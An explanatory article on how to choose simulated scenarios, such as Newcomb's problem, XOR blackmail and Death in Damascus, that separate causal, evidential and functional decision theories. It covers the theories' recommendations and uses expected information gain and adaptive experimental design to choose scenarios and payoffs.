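# Testing formal decision theories in simulated environments: how to choose scenarios that tell them apart

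## The competing theories, the standard scenarios and what each theory recommends

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, given what an agent believes and how much it values each possible outcome. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, and computer scientists have turned some of them into formal models of artificial agents. The leading theories recommend the same action for most everyday choices, which makes them hard to compare. If a researcher builds an agent on each of two theories and both agents behave alike in a simulated environment, the run gives no evidence about which theory an agent follows or which does better. The researcher needs a separating scenario, in which the two theories recommend different behaviour, so that behaviour is evidence for one over the other.

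The oldest of the standard scenarios is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Many later ones vary or reverse it. Philosophers designed them for arguments rather than experiments, so the descriptions often leave out details that a simulation has to specify. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds no consensus on which theory is right after decades of debate, and attributes this partly to authors using different notations and leaving key concepts undefined.

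### Policies, bandits and predictors

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses the word more narrowly, only for deterministic policies, which map the history so far to a single next action. The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5. Nearly all the disagreement between the rival theories is about which probabilities to use as weights.

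Much experimental work on learning agents uses bandits. A bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward. The usual score is regret, which is the expected reward of the best available policy minus the reward the agent obtained. If one arm pays $1 with probability 0.7 and another pays $1 with probability 0.5, the best policy earns $70 on average over 100 pulls. An agent that splits its pulls equally earns about $60, so its regret is about $10.

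In an ordinary bandit, the reward depends on the arm chosen and on chance. In a policy-dependent environment, rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of autonomous vehicles whose driving style human drivers learn to anticipate. In the philosophers' scenarios, the dependence usually comes from a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice or reads its policy and sets the payoffs accordingly.

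### The theories and their formulas

An agent chooses an action a while uncertain about the state of the world s, and u(a, s) is the value of the outcome if the agent does a in s. The three main theories all recommend the action with the largest weighted sum of these values across states, but they differ in how they set the weights.

- Evidential decision theory: Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)
- Causal decision theory: Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)
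- Functional decision theory: Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. The agent weights the value of each outcome by P(s | a), the ordinary conditional probability of state s given act a, so every correlation between act and state counts, whatever its cause.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It has several formulations, and the one above uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator. To compute P(s | do(a)), one takes a causal graph, sets the act to a regardless of what would normally cause it, and recomputes only the variables causally downstream of the act. A state that the act cannot influence therefore keeps its prior probability. For such states, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the two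 theories differ only in whether the agent uses P(s | a) or P(s).

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule to choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) keeps CDT's method of intervening on a graph, but intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function instead of on the act. This function, written FDT(P, G), is the mathematical function the agent computes from its probability distribution P and its graph of dependencies G. Setting the function's output changes both the act and any forecast that someone made by modelling the function. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, compares the three theories more plainly. It says that an EDT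 agent chooses "the most auspicious action", a CDT agent chooses the action with the best effects, and an FDT agent chooses the output that does best when every instance of its algorithm is counted.

The formulas need different inputs from the programmer. EDT needs only a probability distribution, but the distribution must give every available act a probability above zero, because conditional probabilities are otherwise undefined. An EDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a suitably extreme prior can make such an agent do anything. CDT also needs a causal graph, and FDT also needs a graph of logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such a graph from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. A simulation's designer knows how the predictor works and can write the graph in,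 but the test then partly measures the designer's own judgement about what depends on what.

A more recent rival is the infra-Bayesian agent, which holds sets of hypotheses and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected value. It assigns no probabilities to the possibilities within a set, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues have programmed such an agent and run it on bandit problems and Newcomb's problem.

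According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the world, leaving aside the agent's own decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying raises the chance of passing, and if nothing else links the two, the student reaches the same decision using either conditional or causal probabilities. A scenario can distinguish the theories only if it includes a state that correlates with the act but isn't an effect of it.

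### Newcomb's problem with numbers

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the agent's choice and left. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing.

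An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Given two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. The CDT agent reasons from the fact that its choice cannot change the contents. If p is its probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

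The example doesn't need a predictor that is 99% accurate. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses 95% and gets expected payoffs of $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing (in pounds in the original). Extending the same calculation shows that, if the predictor is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers, an EDT agent is indifferent at an accuracy of 50.05% and one-boxes at anything higher. An experimenter can therefore use a crude predictor, provided the agent knows how accurate it is. An EDT agent that wrongly believes the predictor is guessing at random will take both boxes, and an observer won't be able to tell it from a CDT agent. Sjölander guards against such confusion by including the agent's subjective model as a separate variable in the definitions of EDT and CDT.

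FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but for a different reason. The predictor forecasts by modelling the agent's decision procedure, so when an FDT agent considers the output "two-box", it considers a world in which the opaque box is probably empty. FDT's recommendation can change if the predictor works differently. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine a predictor that uses only eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because the forecast does not depend on its decision procedure. Specifying only that "the predictor is 99% accurate" therefore does not determine what FDT recommends.

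In Newcomb's problem with the usual predictor, most CDT agents leave with $1,000 and most EDT and FDT agents leave with $1,000,000. Philosophers disagree about whether the larger payoff counts in favor of one-boxing.

### Five other scenarios

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy replaces the predictor with a second agent who reasons in the same way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no causal effect on the copy's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate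 too. An FDT agent cooperates because the same function produces both choices. EDT can recommend cooperation even if the copy is imperfect. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. If each is 80% likely to do what the other does, the expected sentence is 4 years given confession and 2.4 years given silence, so EDT recommends silence.

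In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor filled the large box if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees two full boxes learns nothing more about their contents from its own choice, so EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, remarks that followers of both theories tend to end up poor in a world of such problems. An accurate predictor forecasts that they would take both boxes and leaves the large one empty.

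FDT recommends one-boxing even when the agent can see the million. It compares the average payoffs of decision procedures that respond differently to seeing a full box. If the agent takes both boxes whenever it sees an empty one, a procedure that one-boxes on "full" earns $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,000 with probability 0.01, an average of $990,010. A procedure that two-boxes on "full" earns $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $11,000. Many philosophers find the recommendation bizarre. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that one-boxers fare better here but holds that taking both boxes is still rational. A behavioural test requires only agreement about what an FDT agent does, and Schwarz and the theory's inventors agree on that even though they disagree about what is rational.

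The smoking lesion is a variant of Newcomb's problem used as an objection to EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion (in some versions a gene) causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Schwarz gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, with a probability of cancer of 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The conditional expected value is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so an EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent smokes because smoking gains 1 unit without changing the chance of cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion neither runs nor predicts anyone's decision procedure. Everitt and colleagues find the story confusing for readers who know that smoking does cause cancer, so they substitute a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and an agent who must decide whether to pet a kitten.

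XOR blackmail is the same objection to EDT with a predictor in place of the lesion. (XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter demanding $1,000, but only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying implies a sound house and a loss of $1,000, while refusing implies termites and a loss of $1,000,000.

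A CDT agent refuses because the termites are already there or not, and paying only costs another $1,000. An FDT agent also refuses, but it reasons about what its decision procedure would bring about. Let p be the probability of termites. With probability p, the homeowner loses $1,000,000 under either policy. With probability 1 − p, a homeowner who would pay loses $1,000, and one who would refuse loses nothing. Levinstein and Soares subtract the payer's $1,000 in both cases, which slightly overstates the cost of paying, since a payer with termites never gets the letter. Refusing has the lower expected loss under either calculation. A programmer who scores simulated agents should subtract the $1,000 only when the agent actually pays.

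In Death in Damascus, named after a folk tale, Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided where to wait by predicting his choice. In Levinstein and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. EDT and FDT agents both stay, because they expect to die either way and staying saves the dollar. A CDT agent can't settle on either option. Once it becomes confident that it will stay, it believes that Death is in Damascus and that fleeing would save its life, but staying looks better once it becomes confident that it will flee. If it begins 90% sure that it will stay, staying has a causal expected value of $100 and fleeing one of $899, but deciding to flee on that basis would make it less sure that it will stay, which would change both values.

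### Which scenarios separate which theories

The table gives the usual reading of each theory. Asterisks mark entries that philosophers dispute.

| Scenario | CDT | EDT | FDT | Stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box* | Take one box | CDT |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | CDT |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain* | Smoke | EDT |
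| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | EDT |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box | FDT |
| Death in Damascus, $1 to flee | No stable choice* | Stay | Stay | CDT |

No row has three different recommendations. In scenarios where every theory makes a definite choice, at least two of the three must agree because the agent has only two options. That argument doesn't apply to Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent may fail to settle on an option, but EDT and FDT still agree there.

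Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is evidence that an agent does not follow CDT, but it does not show whether the agent follows EDT or FDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think EDT is flawed, but in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* they similarly deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates the flaw, because other theories, including FDT, also recommend taking one box.

Two scenarios are enough to tell the three theories apart if a different theory disagrees with the other two in each. In Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, for example, a CDT agent takes both boxes and refuses to pay, an EDT agent takes one box and pays, and an FDT agent takes one box and refuses to pay. Pairing either scenario with the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem also works. Pairing Newcomb's problem with the copy dilemma doesn't separate EDT from FDT, however often the researcher repeats the pair,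 because EDT and FDT recommend the same action in both scenarios and only CDT differs.

A pair of two-option scenarios can also show that an agent follows none of the three theories. The pair allows four patterns of behaviour, and the theories account for only three. The fourth, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and then paying the blackmailer, fits none of the theories, at least as the table states them. A single two-option scenario on which the theories disagree can't show this, because at least one theory recommends each option.

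### The disputed entries

The asterisk on the smoking lesion refers to the "tickle defence" of EDT, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire (the "tickle") and treat it as evidence of the lesion. Once the agent has done so, its choice to smoke or abstain provides no further evidence about the lesion. The probability of cancer is then the same given either act, so the EDT agent smokes for the extra unit of value, as a CDT agent does.

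Eells also applied the defence to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires are a common cause of the choice and the forecast. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the defence fully succeeds, two of the contrasts between EDT and CDT disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the replies. Some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and a decision theory should have advice for them too. Others know them but are unsure how they lead to a choice. Simon Huttegger, who worked out a more recent reconciliation of the two theories, concedes that they may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A simulation can easily create that situation by letting the predictor, but not the agent, read the agent's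 code. The agent's choice then still gives it evidence about the forecast. An experimenter who wants the table's entry for EDT in Newcomb's problem should therefore specify how much the agent knows about itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the smoking lesion for a different reason, which matters for simulation. In a population of EDT agents nobody smokes, so smoking cannot correlate with the lesion, and an EDT agent that believes it does has a false model of its world. The scenario works only if the population decides in some other way and the EDT agent does not know this. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example, and for testing this seems right. XOR blackmail separates EDT from CDT better, because the tickle defence does not help there. Even an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge finds, after reading the letter, that paying correlates with having no termites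 and refusing with having them.

EDT also has two natural extensions to scenarios with several steps, according to Everitt and colleagues. The agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the world, or it can treat its whole future policy as evidence. The two versions agree when there is only one decision, as in every entry in the table. CDT has only one natural extension.

Those troubles are why Death in Damascus has an asterisk. Causal theorists agree that the man's beliefs about what he will do should shift as he deliberates, and on one influential account they settle where staying and fleeing look equally good. If fleeing costs $1, he then gives staying a probability of 0.5005. According to Levinstein and Soares, James Joyce allows the man to do either at that point, while Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines only what he should believe. For each option, Dmitri Gallow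 and David Barnett instead assume that the agent takes it and subtract the other option's payoff from its own. Staying scores $0 − $999 = −$999 and fleeing scores −$1 − $1,000 = −$1,001, so the man should stay, as EDT and FDT also recommend.

A policy is ratifiable if it uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a ratifiable option exists if the man can toss a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Levinstein and Soares stipulate that Death can predict any mental coin-toss, so their CDT agent flees just under half the time and dies wherever it goes. The designer of a simulation therefore has to choose whether the predictor has access to the agent's random numbers.

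Causal theorists disagree about other cases too. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that CDT is a family of theories that all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In his example, an agent chooses between Up and Down after a very accurate predictor has forecast the choice. If the predictor expected Up, then Up pays 34 and Down pays 22. If it expected Down, then Up pays 40 and Down pays 44. Neither option is better in both cases, so dominance doesn't settle the choice. Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson compare the payoffs for correct forecasts, 34 and 44, and choose Down, as EDT does. Gallow, Barnett and two others in effect compare the row totals, 74 and 66, and choose Up. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either choice. Joyce's answer depends on how likely the agent thought each choice was when deliberation began. A result "for CDT" in this kind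 of scenario is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter says which version the agent runs.

A variant of Death in Damascus from Levinstein and Soares avoids this dispute. It adds a third destination, Mount Olympus, where the climb is expensive but those who die there get to converse with the gods. Dying on Olympus is worth a net $500 and surviving there −$1, while in Damascus or Aleppo dying is worth $0 and surviving $1,000. Both cities therefore pay more than Olympus wherever Death is waiting, so every standard version of CDT rejects Olympus. EDT and FDT agents go there, because they expect to meet Death wherever they go and prefer $500 to nothing. An experimenter can use this scenario to test CDT without first choosing among its versions.

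## Choosing scenarios by how well they separate the theories

The table of recommendations shows where the theories disagree, but a researcher still has to decide which scenarios to run, in what order and with what payoffs. The table also leaves out mistakes. Real agents make them, and a researcher learns less from a trial when the agent might have chosen by accident. Statisticians treat decisions about what to run as a problem of experimental design. They score each possible experiment by how much they expect to learn from it, then run the one with the best score.

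People who build test environments for learning agents have usually relied on less formal criteria. In 2019 Ian Osband and colleagues at DeepMind released the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning, a collection of small environments for agents that learn from rewards. They wanted each environment to target one core issue, such as memory or exploration, and to be simple, challenging, scalable and fast to run. Scenarios for testing decision theories should also target one issue and leave out distractions. Difficulty matters less, since Newcomb's problem takes two lines of arithmetic and still separates CDT from EDT, and even a hard maze can't separate them if both agents take the same route.

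### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of a scenario is the average amount by which the agent's choice will reduce the researcher's uncertainty about which theory the agent follows. It is also known as the mutual information between theory and choice. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956, and Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, use it to design bandit experiments. For a scenario d, theories t and possible choices y, it is

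U(d) = Σ P(t) · P(y | t, d) · log₂ [ P(t | y, d) / P(t) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of theory and choice. P(t) is the researcher's probability for theory t before the trial, P(y | t, d) is the probability that an agent following t makes choice y, and P(t | y, d) is the researcher's probability for t after seeing the choice. The unit is the bit, which is what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

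An equivalent formula, which is easier to use by hand, starts with the uncertainty about the choice before the trial and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher already knew the theory. For a choice between two options with probabilities q and 1 − q, the uncertainty is H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q). It is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1.

Suppose CDT, EDT and FDT are equally likely, and the researcher runs one trial of Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs. If agents never err, only a CDT agent takes both boxes, so the probability of two-boxing is 1/3. Anyone who knew the theory would know the choice, so there is nothing to subtract:

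U = H(1/3) = 0.92 bits

If agents take the wrong option 10% of the time, the probability of two-boxing is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.367, and knowing the theory would leave an uncertainty of H(0.1):

U = H(0.367) − H(0.1) = 0.948 − 0.469 = 0.48 bits

An error rate of 10% therefore loses nearly half the information. An agent that takes both boxes then has an 82% probability of being a CDT agent, compared with 100% if agents made no errors.

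Identifying which of three equally likely theories an agent follows takes 1.58 bits of information, and a scenario with two options can yield at most 1 bit. This is another way to see why one standard scenario can't identify the agent's theory. When the theories are equally likely, the formula also gives the standard scenarios the same score. For flawless agents, XOR blackmail, where EDT differs from the other two theories, and the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where FDT does, both score 0.92 bits as well.

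### Why the second scenario depends on the first result

The scores change once the researcher has seen a choice. Suppose the agents follow their theories without error. If the agent took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it follows CDT and no second scenario is needed. If it took one box, EDT and FDT remain, with probability 1/2 each. XOR blackmail would then yield one bit, which is enough to identify the agent's theory, while running Newcomb's problem again would yield no information.

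With a 10% error rate, the researcher always has some uncertainty left, and the best way to reduce it depends on which of the two results occurred. The table gives the expected information gain, in bits, of a second trial.

| Result of the first Newcomb trial | Newcomb's problem again | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took one box | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Agent took both boxes | 0.33 | 0.19 |

If the agent one-boxes, EDT and FDT each have a probability of 47%, and XOR blackmail separates them. If the agent two-boxes, CDT is well ahead, and the main question is whether the agent took both boxes by mistake. Repeating Newcomb's problem tests CDT against both rivals, whereas XOR blackmail would test it only against EDT. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem has the same scores as XOR blackmail.

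Choosing each new scenario this way, based on all the results so far, is called adaptive design optimisation. Its advantage here is small. A researcher who adapts expects 0.46 bits from the second trial, compared with 0.41 for one who always runs XOR blackmail second and 0.20 for one who always repeats Newcomb's problem. Most of the benefit comes from not repeating a scenario without a reason, which a fixed plan can also achieve.

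These figures hold only if errors are independent from trial to trial. A deterministic program that takes both boxes because of a bug will do so every time, so a hundred identical runs give no more evidence than one. Repetition helps only if something that could cause an error changes between runs, such as the agent's random numbers or the training run that produced the agent.

### Checking a design before running it

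A researcher can estimate how well a design works by simulating it. The researcher creates agents that follow each theory, runs them through the scenarios, infers each agent's theory from its choices alone, and counts how often the inference is right. The results go in a table called a confusion matrix. The one below compares two designs of two trials each, with a 10% error rate. The researcher picks the theory that makes the observed choices most probable and breaks ties at random.

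| Agent's actual theory | Newcomb's problem and copy dilemma: judged CDT / EDT / FDT | Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail: judged CDT / EDT / FDT |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 87% / 6.5% / 6.5% | 85.5% / 5.5% / 9% |
| EDT | 7% / 46.5% / 46.5% | 5.5% / 85.5% / 9% |
| FDT | 7% / 46.5% / 46.5% | 9.5% / 9.5% / 81% |

Pairing Newcomb's problem with the copy dilemma identifies CDT agents slightly more often than pairing it with XOR blackmail, because both trials separate CDT from the other two theories. But the researcher still has to guess between EDT and FDT, so the overall success rate is only 60%, compared with 84% for the XOR blackmail pairing with the same number of trials. Running more trials of the copy dilemma pairing would not help much, because its success rate can never exceed two in three.

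Confusion matrices count right and wrong verdicts but don't show how strong the evidence was. *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* (Schreiber, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examines the distribution of Bayes factors that a planned bandit experiment is likely to produce. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one theory divided by its probability under another. With a 10% error rate, each Newcomb trial multiplies or divides the Bayes factor for CDT over EDT by 9. If a CDT agent plays three trials, there is a 73% chance of a factor of 729 in favour of CDT, a 24% chance of a factor of only 9, and a 3% chance that the evidence favours EDT. With five trials, the chance of a factor of at least 729 for the right theory rises to 92%. Researchers can use these probabilities to choose the number of trials in advance.

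### How payoffs set the separating power

So far the calculations have taken the theories' recommendations as fixed. In Newcomb's problem they depend on the payoffs. Call the small prize s, the large prize L and the predictor's accuracy a, and assume that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. An EDT agent expects aL from one box and (1 − a)L + s from both. It takes one box only if

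aL > (1 − a)L + s, which means a > 1/2 + s/(2L)

The usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 give the threshold of 0.5005 from the previous section. The threshold rises to 0.55 if the large prize is $10,000, to 0.75 if it is $2,000, and to 0.9995 if it is $1,001. In the last case, a predictor with 99% accuracy is below the threshold, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. FDT gives the same figures as EDT in the ordinary version of the problem, so all three theories agree and the expected information gain is zero, even though the scenario's wording has barely changed. Tests that give language models a version of the problem with changed payoffs can fail in the same way.

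Other scenarios have their own thresholds. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both prisoners might serve five years if they both confess and one year if they both stay silent, while a prisoner who confesses alone goes free and the other serves eight years. With these terms, EDT recommends silence only if each prisoner is more than two-thirds likely to do what the other does. A designer who changes the prison terms has to recalculate the threshold.

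Payoffs also matter when the predictor's accuracy is above the threshold, if agents are more likely to err when two options look nearly equal to them. A CDT agent always prefers two-boxing by exactly s, while an EDT agent prefers one-boxing by (2a − 1)L − s. With the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, these margins are $1,000 and $979,000. The CDT agent's margin is only a thousandth of the large prize, so small errors in its estimates could easily make it take one box. Raising the small prize to $490,000 gives both agents a margin of $490,000, while the threshold rises only to 0.745. Nozick's lopsided prizes suit philosophers because they make two-boxing look costly, but a bigger small prize is probably better for an experiment on noisy agents.

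### An optimised game against the experts' choice

Researchers who study human behaviour have used these methods for longer than those who study artificial agents, and some have checked whether calculation improves on a specialist's judgement. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) did so in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, using the Stop-Go game, which Mahmoud El-Gamal and Thomas Palfrey had studied in 1996. The game is randomly in one of two states, and only Player 1 learns which. Player 1 can choose Stop, which pays both players 1 unit, or Go. If Player 1 chooses Go, Player 2 chooses Left or Right without knowing the state. One player then gets nothing and the other gets either 2 units or a prize A, depending on the state and on Player 2's choice. The experimenter sets the probability of the first state and the value of A, which is between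 2 and 6.

The design had to separate three models of how people play. In the first, players follow the game's equilibrium, in which each does the best they can given what the others do. The second is the same, except that Player 2 learns nothing about the state from seeing Player 1 choose Go. In the third, players use past play to predict what their opponents will do. Balietti and colleagues scored each design by how far the equilibrium model's predictions diverged from those of the other two, a one-sided relative of expected information gain. Computing the score exactly would have required the probability of every possible record of play, and five pairs playing three rounds can produce about 35 trillion records. They instead simulated 10,000 records for each design they examined, and used a search algorithm to concentrate on promising designs. The whole calculation took about an hour on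 a laptop.

The best design had equally likely states and a prize barely above 2, which made it the cheapest available. Balietti and colleagues also asked 811 researchers, mostly in economics and related fields, to choose the settings. Only 55 completed the survey. Their answers varied widely, and their median confidence rating was 2 out of 5. The most common answer was equally likely states, as in the calculated optimum, and a prize of 6, the highest allowed. Respondents may have chosen a high prize because economists often assume that higher stakes make people concentrate, but higher stakes did not make the three models' predictions differ more.

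The researchers then recruited online players for five designs: the calculated optimum, the experts' choice, El-Gamal and Palfrey's original with a prize of 3.33, one with a medium predicted score, and one with a low predicted score. The models differed most in how well they explained the data for the calculated optimum and the original, both of which had high predicted scores. This is encouraging, but each design used groups of only 14 people, and the researchers compared predicted and actual separation by eye. The optimal prize was just above 2, but the test used exactly 2 because people would not notice the difference between 2.000 and 2.001, although a programmed agent would.

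In the same data, the equilibrium model did best overall, but the model of players who learn from past play did best under the experts' design. Balietti and colleagues took this disagreement as a hint that a model was missing, and added a simple reinforcement-learning model, in which people repeat actions that have been rewarded. It beat the other three under all five designs. The optimised experiment had therefore separated the original models, but the winner was still wrong. A team that ran only that experiment would have had strong evidence for the equilibrium model and no sign that a better model was missing.

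### Optimised bandits and their extreme probabilities

Valentin and colleagues optimised a three-armed bandit to tell apart three models of how people balance exploring new options against using good ones. In the first model, people tend to repeat a choice that was just rewarded, and otherwise switch to an arm that seems promising. In the second, they usually take the arm with the best record, but also prefer either to repeat or to avoid their last choice. The third has a hidden state, either "explore" or "exploit", that changes as rewards come in.

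All three can produce simulated choices, but the formula for expected information gain requires the probability of a given series of choices, which is hard to calculate for these models. The researchers instead simulated 50,000 players for each of 400 candidate designs, trained a neural network on 40,000 of them, and used it to estimate the gain from the other 10,000. The same method would suit complicated artificial agents, which are usually easy to run but hard to analyse.

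Each player faced two blocks of 30 choices. The best design gave the arms reward probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.6 in one block, and 1, 1 and 0 in the other. Valentin and colleagues had not expected this, since bandit experiments almost always use moderate probabilities. A bandit with two arms that always pay separates these models well, even though earning money in it is trivial. A player who keeps switching between those two arms can't be reacting to a loss, so the switching must come from a taste for variety. In an ordinary bandit, chance losses would give the player other reasons to switch and hide the difference between the models.

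The estimated information gain of this design was 0.67 nats (0.97 bits). The maximum is 1.58 bits if the three models start out equally likely. The next-best peak the researchers found in the space of designs scored 0.53 nats (0.76 bits). For a baseline, they drew reward probabilities at random from a distribution that favours moderate values, as in an earlier experiment with 451 people. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition*, had already compared the confusion matrices of the two designs using simulated players, whose true model is known. They identified the right model considerably more often with the optimised design than with the baseline.

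A later experiment with 326 people gave a less tidy result. The optimised design left the researchers less uncertain about which model fitted each person, as they had hoped. But it also changed the answer:

| Design | Repeats wins | Taste for repeating or switching | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| Baseline | 36% | 14% | 51% |

The researchers had assigned people to designs at random, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may use different strategies when rewards are reliable and when they are not, which none of the three models includes. Whatever the cause, the human data can't show that the optimised design was more accurate, because the true model of people's choices is unknown and a method can give more confident results that are more often wrong. The evidence for accuracy comes from the simulations,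 where one of the three models had produced the choices.

A verdict about which decision theory an agent follows holds only for the scenarios that produced it. If an agent looks like a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and like an EDT agent in the copy dilemma, the researcher shouldn't average the two results, because the agent may be switching between procedures or following one that isn't among the theories being tested.

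### When the prior or the list is wrong

Expected information gain depends on the probabilities the researcher gives the theories beforehand. If EDT has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, XOR blackmail yields 0.97 bits from a flawless agent and Newcomb's problem only 0.72. A researcher who is already sure that the agent does not follow CDT will see no value in Newcomb's problem. If each theory assigns a definite probability to every choice, the Bayes factor between two theories does not depend on these prior probabilities. Two researchers with different priors might therefore choose different scenarios, but they would agree on how strongly each result favored one theory over another.

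That protection fails when the theories have unknown parameters, such as an error rate or the agent's belief about the predictor's accuracy. The researcher then has to guess how the parameters are distributed. This guess affects both the choice of scenario and the interpretation of the results, because optimal design relies on a model for both, as *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out.

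Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated what happens when the guess is bad. In one set of simulations, the task was to choose how long to wait before testing people's memories, in order to tell whether memory fades along a power law or an exponential curve. They tried two priors meant to be neutral about the parameters, one spreading probability evenly over the parameter values and the other over the possible data. When they generated the data using one prior and analysed it using the other, the analysis initially favoured the wrong model. Adaptive design made this error worse than a fixed set of delays did, because it kept choosing the tests that should have been most decisive if its assumptions were right, and those tests were unlikely to reveal that the assumptions were wrong. When the model was known and only its parameters were in question, adaptive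 design beat the fixed delays even with a bad prior.

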